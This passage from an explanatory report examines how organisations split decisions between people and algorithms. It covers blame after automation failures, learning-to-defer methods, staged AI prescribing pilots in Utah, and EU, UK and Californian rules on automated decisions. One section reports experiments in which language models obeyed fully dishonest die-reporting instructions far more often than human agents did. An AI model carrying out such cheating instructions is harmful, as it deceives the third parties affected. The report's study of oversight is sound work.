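The official investigation described problems with the aircraft's warnings and the pilots' training as well as the pilots' errors, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had started replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. Elish points out that American aviation rules make the pilot in command the final authority over a flight and directly responsible for it. She adds that these rules stayed the same for decades while computers took over most of the flying. In Aghion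 and Tirole's terms, the blame fell on the people with formal authority, although much of the real authority had moved elsewhere.

In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal shifted blame for the 2009 Paris-Rio crash from the pilots to Air France and Airbus. It convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). A lower court had acquitted both in 2023, but the presiding judge said it had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. The appeal court fined each company the maximum, €225,000, and both plan to appeal, according to dpa-AFX's *French Court Rules Air France And Airbus Guilty In 2009 Plane Crash* (2026).

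The misplaced blame may therefore be temporary, though 17 years is a long time. Elish expects it mostly just after a well-publicised accident, when people want an explanation and the operator is the easiest person to find. By contrast, the accidents involving the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, became public nearly two years after the first overdose. By then, inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer.

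Elish's cases are a handful of famous accidents, so they can't show how often this happens. The pilots of Flight 447 also made a basic flying error, so they bear some responsibility. But the idea does identify a bad incentive for organisations. Suppose an employer gives a reviewer five seconds to approve each payment. She will catch almost no bad payments, but her name will be on every one that goes through. If her managers would otherwise be blamed, they have a reason to keep her in the job even though she is no use as a check.

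### Delegating to feel less responsible

A person who would rather not answer for a decision can also delegate it. In experiments by Hüholt and Szech, participants chose between two real donations, one that paid for a mosquito net for one child and one that paid for vitamin A for seven children. The net was the default, and the researchers paid out one decision in ten. Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision, some to an AI and others to another participant. If they did, they would never learn the result.

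Most people in both experiments kept the decision themselves. In the first, 17 per cent delegated to the AI and 7 per cent to the person. In the second, which had larger and more representative samples, 28 per cent delegated to the AI and 18 per cent to the person.

It is harder to say whether those who delegated were trying to escape responsibility. When the donation was real instead of hypothetical, delegation to the AI rose from 26 to 30 per cent, while delegation to a person fell from 21 to 16 per cent. People who delegated reported feeling less responsible, especially if they had delegated to the AI, but they may have felt less responsible to begin with. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of those who chose the AI said they did so because it would decide better, and only 19 per cent mentioned responsibility. Among the few who chose a person, 44 per cent mentioned responsibility.

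Hüholt and Szech suspect that the favourable opinion of the AI was partly an excuse. Participants who could delegate to it rated its ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Participants who could delegate only to a person rated it 2.47 in both cases. The AI was equally good in every condition, so people seem to have rated it more highly when that was convenient. The difference is small and probably explains only part of the AI's appeal.

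*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, by Tontrup and Sprigman, reports an experiment in which each participant divided $10 between themselves and a stranger. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the stranger a payment code, but this made the experiment take much longer. About 35 per cent used ChatGPT anyway, and they gave the stranger significantly less than the others did.

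The more generous types, who would normally be expected to give more, involved ChatGPT most often. This counts against the explanation that people who planned to keep more of the money were simply keener to use it. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that the more generous participants had the most guilt to avoid. They also ran a version with an ordinary computer program in place of ChatGPT, to separate the effect of passing responsibility to an AI from the effect of using any machine.

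How people instruct a machine can affect their honesty as much as whether they delegate to it at all. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which people earned more by reporting higher die rolls than they had seen. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75 per cent when they had to write explicit rules for a machine to follow. When they only had to set the machine a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, no more than 16 per cent asked for full accuracy.

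A person who gives software the rule "if the die shows 2, report 6" can't avoid knowing that she is cheating, but if she only turns a dial towards profit, she can tell herself that she never asked for a lie. Many firms give their software a goal in this way. For example, a shop owner who tells a software sales agent to maximise revenue doesn't have to think about what it will tell customers.

Köbis and colleagues also compared human agents with language models that received written instructions. People didn't always request more cheating from machines than from other people, but the machines were far more likely than the human agents to obey fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions reduced the machines' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. An employee may refuse a dishonest instruction, so a firm that replaces employees with software may lose that check.

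### The organisation still answers

People who feel less responsible for a decision are no less liable for it. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to another page on the site, where the airline stated that it didn't accept claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay.

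In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, to a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another.

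The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the sum was tiny, but the reasoning is hard to fault because a company that could blame its chatbot would have little reason to make it accurate. The tribunal only had to decide between a customer and an airline, however. After a company pays for its software's mistake, its managers still choose whom to hold responsible inside the company. The employee who was supposed to check the answers is easier to discipline than the executive who decided that one employee could check them all.

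## How can authority be divided case by case and shifted over time?

An organisation can give an algorithm the final word on some cases and a person the final word on others. An insurer, for example, could let software settle routine claims and send difficult ones to a claims handler. Computer scientists call this *deferral*. The insurer can later change which claims the software settles, as it learns how well the software and the handlers decide.

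### The basic rule

The algorithm should decide a case if

its expected loss < the person's expected loss + the cost of the person's review

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims. A wrong decision costs it £200 on average, and a handler's review costs £10. The software sorts the claims into three bands by its level of confidence.

| Software's confidence | Claims | Software wrong | Handler wrong | Loss per claim, software | Loss per claim, handler (with review) |
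|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 2% | 5% | £4 | £20 |
| Medium | 200 | 10% | 8% | £20 | £26 |
| Low | 100 | 35% | 15% | £70 | £40 |

The rule gives the high and medium bands to the software and the low band to the handlers.

| Who decides | Wrong decisions | Cost of errors | Cost of review | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handlers decide everything | 66 | £13,200 | £10,000 | £23,200 |
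| Software decides everything | 69 | £13,800 | £0 | £13,800 |
| Handlers decide the low band | 49 | £9,800 | £1,000 | £10,800 |
| Handlers decide the medium and low bands | 45 | £9,000 | £3,000 | £12,000 |

The handlers and the software make about the same number of mistakes overall, but on different claims, so dividing the work between them prevents about a quarter of the mistakes. Giving the handlers the medium band as well would prevent four more, but preventing each one would cost £500 in reviews and save only £200. If a wrong decision cost more than £500, the handlers should have that band too.

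### Badly calibrated confidence

The rule works only if the insurer knows how often the software is wrong in each band. A confidence score is *calibrated* if, among claims where the software reports 98 per cent confidence, it is right 98 per cent of the time. Suppose the software reports 98 per cent for the high band but is wrong on 12 per cent of those claims. Each of those claims then costs £24 on average instead of £4, and the total loss under divided authority rises to £24,800, which is more than if handlers decided every claim.

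Smaller miscalibrations may not change which claims the software should decide. It should keep deciding claims in the high band as long as it is wrong on fewer than 10 per cent of them, so the insurer only needs to know whether the true error rate is above or below 10 per cent. To check, the insurer can thoroughly investigate a random 100 of these claims. It should find about two errors if the score is right and about 12 if the true rate is 12 per cent.

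### Leaving people the hardest cases

Dividing the claims raises the handlers' error rate from 6.6 to 15 per cent because they no longer see the easy ones. A manager who compares the two figures might conclude that the handlers have become careless and give more of their claims to the software, which would do worse on them.

The handlers may also lose some of their skill. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people with the tasks a machine can't do, while taking away the everyday practice that would prepare them. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 were in this position when the autopilot switched off. If the handlers' error rate on the low band rises from 15 to 30 per cent, each of those claims costs the insurer £70, the same as if the software had decided it. Hard claims probably also take longer to review. If reviewing one costs £40 instead of £10,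 giving it to a handler again has no advantage.

The insurer can send the handlers some routine claims at random to keep them in practice. Fifty claims from the high band would add £800 to the total of £10,800. If the handlers don't know which claims these are, their answers also give an early sign of whether the software's confidence is calibrated.

### Learning to defer

The three bands depend only on the software's confidence. But a claim with low confidence may be just as hard for a handler, for example because the only photograph of the damage is blurred. A handler may also judge a claim better than the software even when the software's confidence is high. A better rule would predict both the software's mistakes and the handler's.

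Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a way to train the algorithm and the deferral rule together. It needs past cases for which the organisation knows both the right answer and what a person decided. The method treats "ask a person" as one more possible answer, so the insurer's software would choose between "pay", "refuse" and "ask". It gives each answer a probability, and training reduces this penalty:

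−log(probability of the right answer) − *c* × log(probability of "ask")

Here *c* is 1 if the person got the case right and 0 if not. The software therefore learns to send people the kinds of claims that they have judged well.

Mozannar and Sontag proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this method defers exactly when the person is more likely to be right than the algorithm. Suppose 70 per cent of claims of a certain type deserve payment, and handlers judge 80 per cent of them correctly. The trained software gives "pay" a probability of 0.39, "refuse" 0.17 and "ask" 0.44. Because "ask" is highest, it passes the claim to a handler. If handlers judged only 60 per cent correctly, "pay" would get 0.44 and "ask" 0.38, so the software would approve the claim itself. This simple version ignores the cost of the handler's time, but an insurer could include it.

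Later research has fixed several weaknesses in the original method. The probability it gives to "ask" also implies an estimate of how often the person is right, found by dividing that probability by one minus itself. If "ask" gets 0.6, the estimate is an impossible 150 per cent. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) avoids this by training a separate yes-or-no prediction of whether the person will be right. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) shows that the original method can miss a perfect division of cases when the model is simple, and proposes a penalty that doesn't have this problem. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor and colleagues, 2024) adapts the rule to staff who weren't in the training data, using a few examples of each person's decisions.

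Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) built CoDoC, a system that learns when to rely on an existing AI's reading of a scan and when to rely on clinicians. On past British mammograms, it produced 25 per cent fewer false alarms than the usual reading by two radiologists, with the same rate of missed cancers. But all these methods learn from decisions people made before deferral changed their work, and old records can't show how radiologists would perform if they spent their days reading only the scans the AI had passed on.

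### Withholding a recommendation

When the law or the staff require a person to decide every case, the organisation can still choose when to show her a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, model an algorithm that can recommend yes, no or nothing. They assume that a recommendation can only move a person towards the recommended action, so its effect depends on what she would have done without it and whether she follows it.

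Suppose a manager judges 100 applicants for sales jobs and 100 for programming jobs. She used to work in sales, so on her own she would judge 90 of the sales applicants correctly, but only 60 of the programming applicants. The algorithm judges 80 correctly in each group. Assume that she and the algorithm make mistakes independently, and that she defers to it half the time when they disagree.

| Correct decisions | Sales | Programming | Total |
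|---|---|---|---|
| Manager sees no recommendations | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Manager sees all recommendations | 85 | 70 | 155 |
| Manager sees recommendations for programmers only | 90 | 70 | 160 |
| Manager decides on sales, algorithm on programming | 90 | 80 | 170 |

Among the sales applicants, she abandons nine correct decisions and only four wrong ones because of the recommendations. The firm gains by withholding the recommendations for these applicants, but it would gain more by letting the algorithm decide on the programmers. Withholding is therefore most useful when the firm can't let the algorithm decide.

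McLaughlin and Spiess tested different recommendation algorithms in an online experiment in which each participant made 25 decisions about hypothetical job applicants. People did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that they would follow it only when unsure. With it, they outperformed both unassisted people and the best algorithm working alone, which few of the combinations described earlier did.

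To design such an algorithm, a firm needs to know where its staff go wrong. If it has only records of decisions they made without help, McLaughlin and Spiess recommend training the algorithm on their mistakes rather than training it to be right on every case. This works if people are more willing to take advice in cases they judge badly. But the pharmacy managers who raised prices too far suggest that people can be confident in exactly those cases. A firm that doesn't want to rely on this assumption can randomise which recommendations people see and measure how the results change.

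### Weighting the algorithm against a reference

If a decision is a number, such as a credit limit, the organisation can follow the algorithm part of the way. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* combines the AI's recommendation with one from a reference method that the organisation has validated independently:

decision = *w* × AI's recommendation + (1 − *w*) × reference recommendation

(The paper calls the weight α, which already has another meaning here.) If a bank's AI recommends a limit of £10,000, its old scorecard recommends £4,000, and the AI's weight *w* is 0.25, the customer gets £5,500. This doesn't work for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a hospital should operate, because there is no option in between.

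At each step, the organisation uses new evidence to update its beliefs about conditions, such as whether the economy is in recession. It then chooses the weight with the highest expected return after penalties for risk, departing from the reference, intervening, and relying on the AI when beliefs are uncertain. It also accounts for how today's weight affects later decisions.

The penalty for uncertainty is proportional to *w* and to a measure called Belief-at-Risk:

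*H* × (1 + *D*) × *C*

*H* measures how uncertain the beliefs are, from 0 to 1. *D* measures how far they have moved since the last step, and *C* is the expected loss. Suppose a recession would cost the bank 10 units and normal times would cost it nothing. If the bank's estimate of the chance of recession has stayed at 5 per cent, Belief-at-Risk is 0.14. If the estimate then rises to 20 per cent, Belief-at-Risk rises to 1.65, and the AI should lose influence. But if the bank becomes certain of a recession, *H* and Belief-at-Risk are both zero, so the other penalties would have to reduce the AI's influence.

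This calculation doesn't use the AI's stated confidence directly. In the tests, changing only that figure left the weight exactly the same, while better evidence from the AI raised the weight. This result follows from how the formula works. Leaving out stated confidence is a sensible precaution against an overconfident model, but the AI can still mislead the organisation because the evidence it supplies updates the beliefs. In the simulations, the state rated most likely under those beliefs was the true one only 54.6 per cent of the time.

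The main tests were simulated investments, with 500 runs for each type of AI.

| Type of AI | Yearly growth, reference | Yearly growth, AI alone | Yearly growth, weighted | Largest fall in value, AI alone | Largest fall in value, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 9.3% |
| Fragile, then fails | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% | 34.8% | 12.5% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.1% | 9.9% |
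| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% | 14.5% | 10.1% |

The weighting prevented most of the damage from a failing AI but captured only a third of the gain from a perfect one. If the four types were equally likely, the weighted method would produce average growth of 4.5 per cent a year, compared with 4.0 for the reference and 3.4 for the AI alone. An organisation with good reason to think its AI is excellent would give up much of the potential gain by using the weighting.

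A simpler rule might do nearly as well. The weighted method beat five alternatives in three of four settings on a score that combines returns with penalties for risky reliance on the AI, but it was built to maximise that kind of score. On risk-adjusted investment returns, it tied on average rank with a rule based on the AI's stated confidence. When the AI was consistently poor, a rule that simply moved decisions towards the reference did slightly better on the combined score.

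### Authority that widens with a track record

Organisations often give new employees more freedom as they prove themselves, and Utah is doing the same with an AI medical assistant that can prescribe. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot there in which its AI diagnoses acne and prescribes treatment without a doctor's visit. Patients answer questions and photograph their faces, then the AI scores the severity and chooses among eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

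*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, physicians must approve each prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them each week. After that, a physician checks a sample of at least 10 per cent every month. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that two physicians approve each prescription in the first stage, and that every prescription carries a physician's licence at all stages. From the 101st patient onwards, a physician is therefore formally the prescriber of treatments that no physician has seen beforehand.

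If an AI makes no errors in 100 or 500 cases, that record can be used to estimate an upper limit on its true error rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with the record.

| Cases without an error | Error rates ruled out with 95 per cent confidence |
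|---|---|
| 100 | Above 3.0% |
| 500 | Above 0.6% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01% |

If an AI has made no mistakes so far, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives an approximate 95 per cent upper limit on its error rate. An AI that made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000 would have a 61 per cent chance of getting through 500 patients without one. That risk might be acceptable for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but not for a drug that could kill a patient who shouldn't have been given it.

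In Utah, a company can reach the second stage only if its AI and the physicians agree in at least 95 per cent of cases. If they disagree on five of 100 cases, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 10 per cent. Not every disagreement is a mistake by the AI, since two dermatologists may also prefer different creams. Agreement can be misleading too, because physicians who see the AI's prescription before forming their own opinion may approve it out of habit, as many users of coding agents do. Asking them to choose a treatment first would give a better test.

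The AI must also catch every "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that requires it to hand the patient to a person. Only patients with such a condition can test this. If five of the first 100 patients have one and the AI catches all five, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45 per cent. If it catches all 25 among 500 patients, the rate could still be as high as 11 per cent. Nolla could test hard stops much faster with invented patients. Its chief medical adviser told KSL that it tried more than 10,000 cases before the launch, and NDTV Profit reports over 96 per cent agreement with doctors in internal tests.

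Monthly sampling is better at catching a sudden decline in accuracy than a rare mistake. Suppose a software update raises the error rate to 5 per cent. If Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions that month, a physician who checks 100 of them and recognises every error will almost certainly find at least one. If it issues only 100 and the physician checks ten, the chance is about 40 per cent. A fixed minimum number of checks would protect patients of a small service better than a fixed percentage.

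Utah asks for stronger evidence where mistakes could do more harm. In another pilot, the company Legion Health uses AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a physician must approve the first 250 renewals in advance and review the next 1,000 afterwards. The physician and the AI must agree on over 98 per cent of the first group and over 99 per cent of the second. A result of nine disagreements in the second group, the most allowed, would still rule out a true disagreement rate above about 1.6 per cent.

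A good record with one kind of case may be weak evidence about another. Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for many common medicines in Utah, could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines needs its own 250. If the original 250 had been spread evenly over five groups, 50 error-free prescriptions in each would have ruled out only error rates above about 6 per cent. The effect of giving AI more authority can also depend on its role. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, simulated a beer supply chain run by AI agents and found that greater independence helped companies near the brewery but harmed those nearer the customer, although the overall link with costs was weak.

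Doctronic's AI also defers to physicians in some cases. It recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and referred the other 28 per cent to a physician, according to TechTarget. A company might be tempted to refer fewer cases, because physicians cost money and a high referral rate can look like failure. Utah therefore treats a referral as the AI working correctly, and writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by referring fewer cases.

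An algorithm's authority should shrink faster than it grows, because one serious mistake is much stronger evidence than one more uneventful case. In Utah, a severe adverse event pauses the AI's independent prescribing and brings back physician approval for every case. A major software update should arguably lead to the same response, since the AI's track record comes from the old version. John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, objects to the whole progression. He told the Los Angeles Times that AI shouldn't practise medicine on its own and that he doubts it can meet the standards expected of people.

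### Sorting by harm and reversibility

Proving that an error is rarer than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without one, and few organisations can wait that long. It is usually much easier to judge in advance how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it. Utah's AI office is less willing to test an AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to reverse. The car-parts shop could divide its decisions on the same basis, as follows.

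| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm | The software moves a slow-selling part to the warehouse | The software sells off an old wiper blade, and the buyer checks a sample of such sales |
| Serious harm | The software orders £20,000 of stock, and the buyer has a day to cancel | The buyer decides whether to drop the only supplier of a brake part |

The shop can also make decisions easier to undo. If it keeps removed parts in the back room for a month before selling them, the software can safely have more authority. Similarly, a bank can hold large payments overnight, and an IT department can keep deleted files for 30 days. When an AI agent's work is irreversible, a firm could ask people to approve the plan rather than each command, since people reject plans far more often than single commands.

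A decision is easy to undo only if somebody will notice the mistake in time. The shop can put the window regulator back on the shelf in five minutes, but it may never learn that the garage now buys its parts elsewhere. Small harms can also add up. Removing one of the garage's parts may cost the shop a few pounds, but removing all of them could lose it the customer, so the software needs a limit on the total as well as on each decision.

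### Individual records and deliberate tests

People could earn authority the way software can. A chain of shops might let buyers overrule its software only if their past overrides have mostly been right. But short records are unreliable. If 100 buyers each guessed on 20 overrides, with an even chance of being right each time, about 25 would get 12 or more right. To tell a buyer who is right 60 per cent of the time from one who is guessing, the chain needs about 150 overrides. A buyer who makes 20 a month reaches that in eight months, but one who makes two a month needs more than six years. The records of the bail judges had a similar problem.

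The chain can allow for luck by pulling each buyer's record towards the average. Suppose buyers' overrides are correct 45 per cent of the time on average, and the chain adds 50 imaginary overrides at that rate to each buyer's record. A buyer with 12 correct out of 20 then scores 49 per cent, while one with 120 out of 200 scores 57 per cent. With a pass mark of 50 per cent, only the second buyer would get the right to overrule. Granting that right by type of case may be easier still, because the chain can pool all its buyers' overrides of, say, new products.

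Dividing authority case by case and shifting it over time both depend on good records. For each case, the organisation should log the algorithm's recommendation and confidence, the software version, the person's own judgement before seeing the recommendation, the final decision and the outcome. The log should also show whether the algorithm acted alone, because an agent that has always asked for help hasn't shown that it can manage without it. Trumpler and colleagues distinguish how independently an agent works in practice from the authority it has.

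Even a complete log can't show what would have happened if the other side had decided. The organisation can find out by ignoring a small random share of overrides, as the car-parts retailer did in some of its stores. This is reasonable for overrides about window regulators, but not for those a doctor makes because she thinks a drug will harm her patient. A hospital could instead randomise whether doctors see a recommendation, as Dane County did with its judge.

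The insurer can test its boundary by sending a random share of the medium band to handlers. Handlers are worth the £10 they cost only if they get fewer than 5 per cent of those claims wrong. The software should keep the band at the assumed error rate of 8 per cent, but the insurer should give it to the handlers if they get only 3 per cent wrong in the sample.

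## What does the law require about who decides?

The law may not allow an insurer to let software decide claims, even those the software decides best. If the software refuses a claim from someone in the European Union and no person takes part, the insurer may be breaking Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Laws on who decides mostly apply when a decision seriously affects a person, such as a refused loan or a dismissal. The car-parts shop can therefore let its software remove window regulators, but it would need legal advice before letting software dismiss the buyer.

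### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the GDPR's examples of a significant effect is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain its own safeguards. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data such as medical records, so a health insurer has less freedom to automate decisions than a car insurer.

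A person can therefore be involved before or after the decision. Article 22 doesn't apply if someone takes a real part before the decision is made. Otherwise, the organisation needs one of the exceptions and usually has to provide a person afterwards for anyone who asks.

Europe's data protection authorities say in guidelines they revised in 2018 that a decision can count as "solely" automated under Article 22 even if a person is involved. Human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. An organisation therefore can't escape Article 22 by having an employee routinely apply the software's output without influencing the result.

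The outcome of a Dutch case about Uber depended on how much its employees had contributed to decisions. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers flagged by its software for suspected fraud, and argued that employees had reviewed the cases. A district court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court disagreed in 2023 because Uber hadn't shown that the employees' part was much more than symbolic.

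### The SCHUFA judgment

In the Uber case, the company that ran the software also made the decision, but case C-634/21 at the EU's Court of Justice involved two companies. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates a score for how likely a person is to repay a debt and sells it to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what the score was based on, it told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that only the lenders made decisions.

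A German court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22. The Court of Justice considered three conditions and ruled on 7 December 2023 that it could.

1. There must be a decision. The Court gave this word a broad meaning, which can include the result of a calculation about someone's ability to pay.
2. The decision must be based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the score without human involvement, so this condition was easy to meet.
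3. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases when a consumer applied for a bank loan, so the score itself had such an effect.

The Court concluded that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that a lender "draws strongly" on to decide whether to grant a loan. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

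Its main practical argument was that treating only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The woman could ask the lender to explain the score, but the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA would know, but would have no duty to tell her.

The judgment moves the legal test from formal towards real authority. SCHUFA had no formal authority over any loan, but its score largely determined who got one. Suppose 1,000 applicants fall below a lender's cut-off. The lender's staff read 50 of the files and refuse the other 950 applicants because of the score. An employee may sign all 950 refusals, but the score has real authority over them, as the software did over the removals that the car-parts buyer approved without looking.

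The Court did not define "strongly", and a refusal rate alone can't show whether staff relied strongly on the scores. If the staff read all 1,000 files carefully and still refuse 950, they may be relying on the same low incomes and missed payments that produced the scores. A court would need to know what the staff looked at, how long they had, and what happened when they disagreed with the score. The test also creates a problem for the credit agency, because whether it has made a decision depends on how lenders use its scores. It could limit that use by contract, but it would have to check that lenders complied.

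A later judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), makes such decisions easier to contest. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had led to the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the credit agency claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or a data protection authority, which decides how much she may see.

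### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the wording. The proposal would turn the right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected to moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

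The proposal left the three exceptions much the same, except that the contract exception would apply even if a person could have taken the decision. For example, if a lender's clerks could decide on small loans within two days, a customer can currently argue that automation isn't necessary, but that argument would fail under the proposal.

In March 2026 EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that the proposal to weaken Article 22 had disappeared from a draft by the Council, which represents the member states, but the official texts show that part of it remained. An explanatory note from April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms that the compromise keeps the prohibition and its limited exemptions. But the looser reading of "necessary" remained in recital 38, an introductory statement that guides how courts interpret the law. The draft negotiating mandate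 of 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), still included it. The lender with the clerks might therefore get most of what the Commission had offered it, though a recital has less legal force than an article.

None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026, but talks can't begin until the European Parliament has its own position, which it didn't have by late October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). As of December 2026, Article 22 therefore still applies in its original wording, as the Court interpreted it in the SCHUFA case.

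### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The GDPR concerns decisions about individuals, whereas the EU AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems for recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and medical devices. The Act divides oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to

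- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

This list of abilities doesn't oblige anyone to approve each decision. A deployer could let most outputs take effect automatically, as long as an overseer can reverse them and stop the system. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border work.

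Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. A junior recruiter who needs her manager's permission to reject the software's shortlist doesn't have the authority. A senior recruiter who can reject it herself but has only five seconds per candidate arguably lacks the support.

However, the Act doesn't set a minimum review time per case or a share of errors that an overseer must catch. A deployer could train its staff and write their authority into a job description, and still have nobody who stops a bad decision. Telling reviewers about automation bias also doesn't remove it. The coding testers had the right to refuse every planted command, but they let most of them through.

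Real authority also affects which systems count as high-risk. A system on the Act's list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task. A provider that calls its software "only advisory" would have to justify this claim. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, so a tool that ranks job applicants by predicted performance would normally stay high-risk, even if a recruiter makes every appointment.

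Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the part of the Digital Omnibus that has become law, gives deployers more time to prepare by postponing the Act's high-risk duties. For stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties apply to stand-alone systems already on the market by the new date only if somebody substantially modifies them afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore buy recruitment software in November 2027 and use it unchanged for years without having to appoint a competent overseer under Article 26, though Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply.

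### Britain and the American states

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since rewritten Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, which took effect in February 2026, an organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions to make most automated decisions, but it must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A prohibition similar to the old one still applies to decisions based on sensitive data.

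The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and a token signature shouldn't count as meaningful. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" in detail, but ministers can make regulations on which kinds of involvement count. A future government could use them to change which decisions legally count as solely automated, without a new Act of Parliament.

California's privacy agency has written a more precise test. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and healthcare. Human review exempts a decision from the rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A reviewer who sees only a score and a green approval button would fail this test.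 These conditions are similar to those Zheng and colleagues set for substantive approval.

If the technology is covered, the business must tell people before using it and explain its use on request. It must usually let them opt out too, unless it offers an appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these requirements.

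If a large delivery company's software picks out drivers for dismissal, the company's duties depend on what its staff do before the dismissals take effect.

| | Nobody looks, or a clerk signs without reading | A trained manager studies the case and can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Needs an exception, and usually review on request | Article 22 probably doesn't apply |
| UK | Allowed, with review on request | The rules on automated decisions probably don't apply |
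| California | Notice, and either an opt-out or an appeal | The rules on automated decisions probably don't apply |

In all three places, the company can avoid the rules by giving the manager real authority. This is a useful incentive if regulators check what the manager does. Otherwise, the easiest response is to call a clerk a manager without giving them any real authority.

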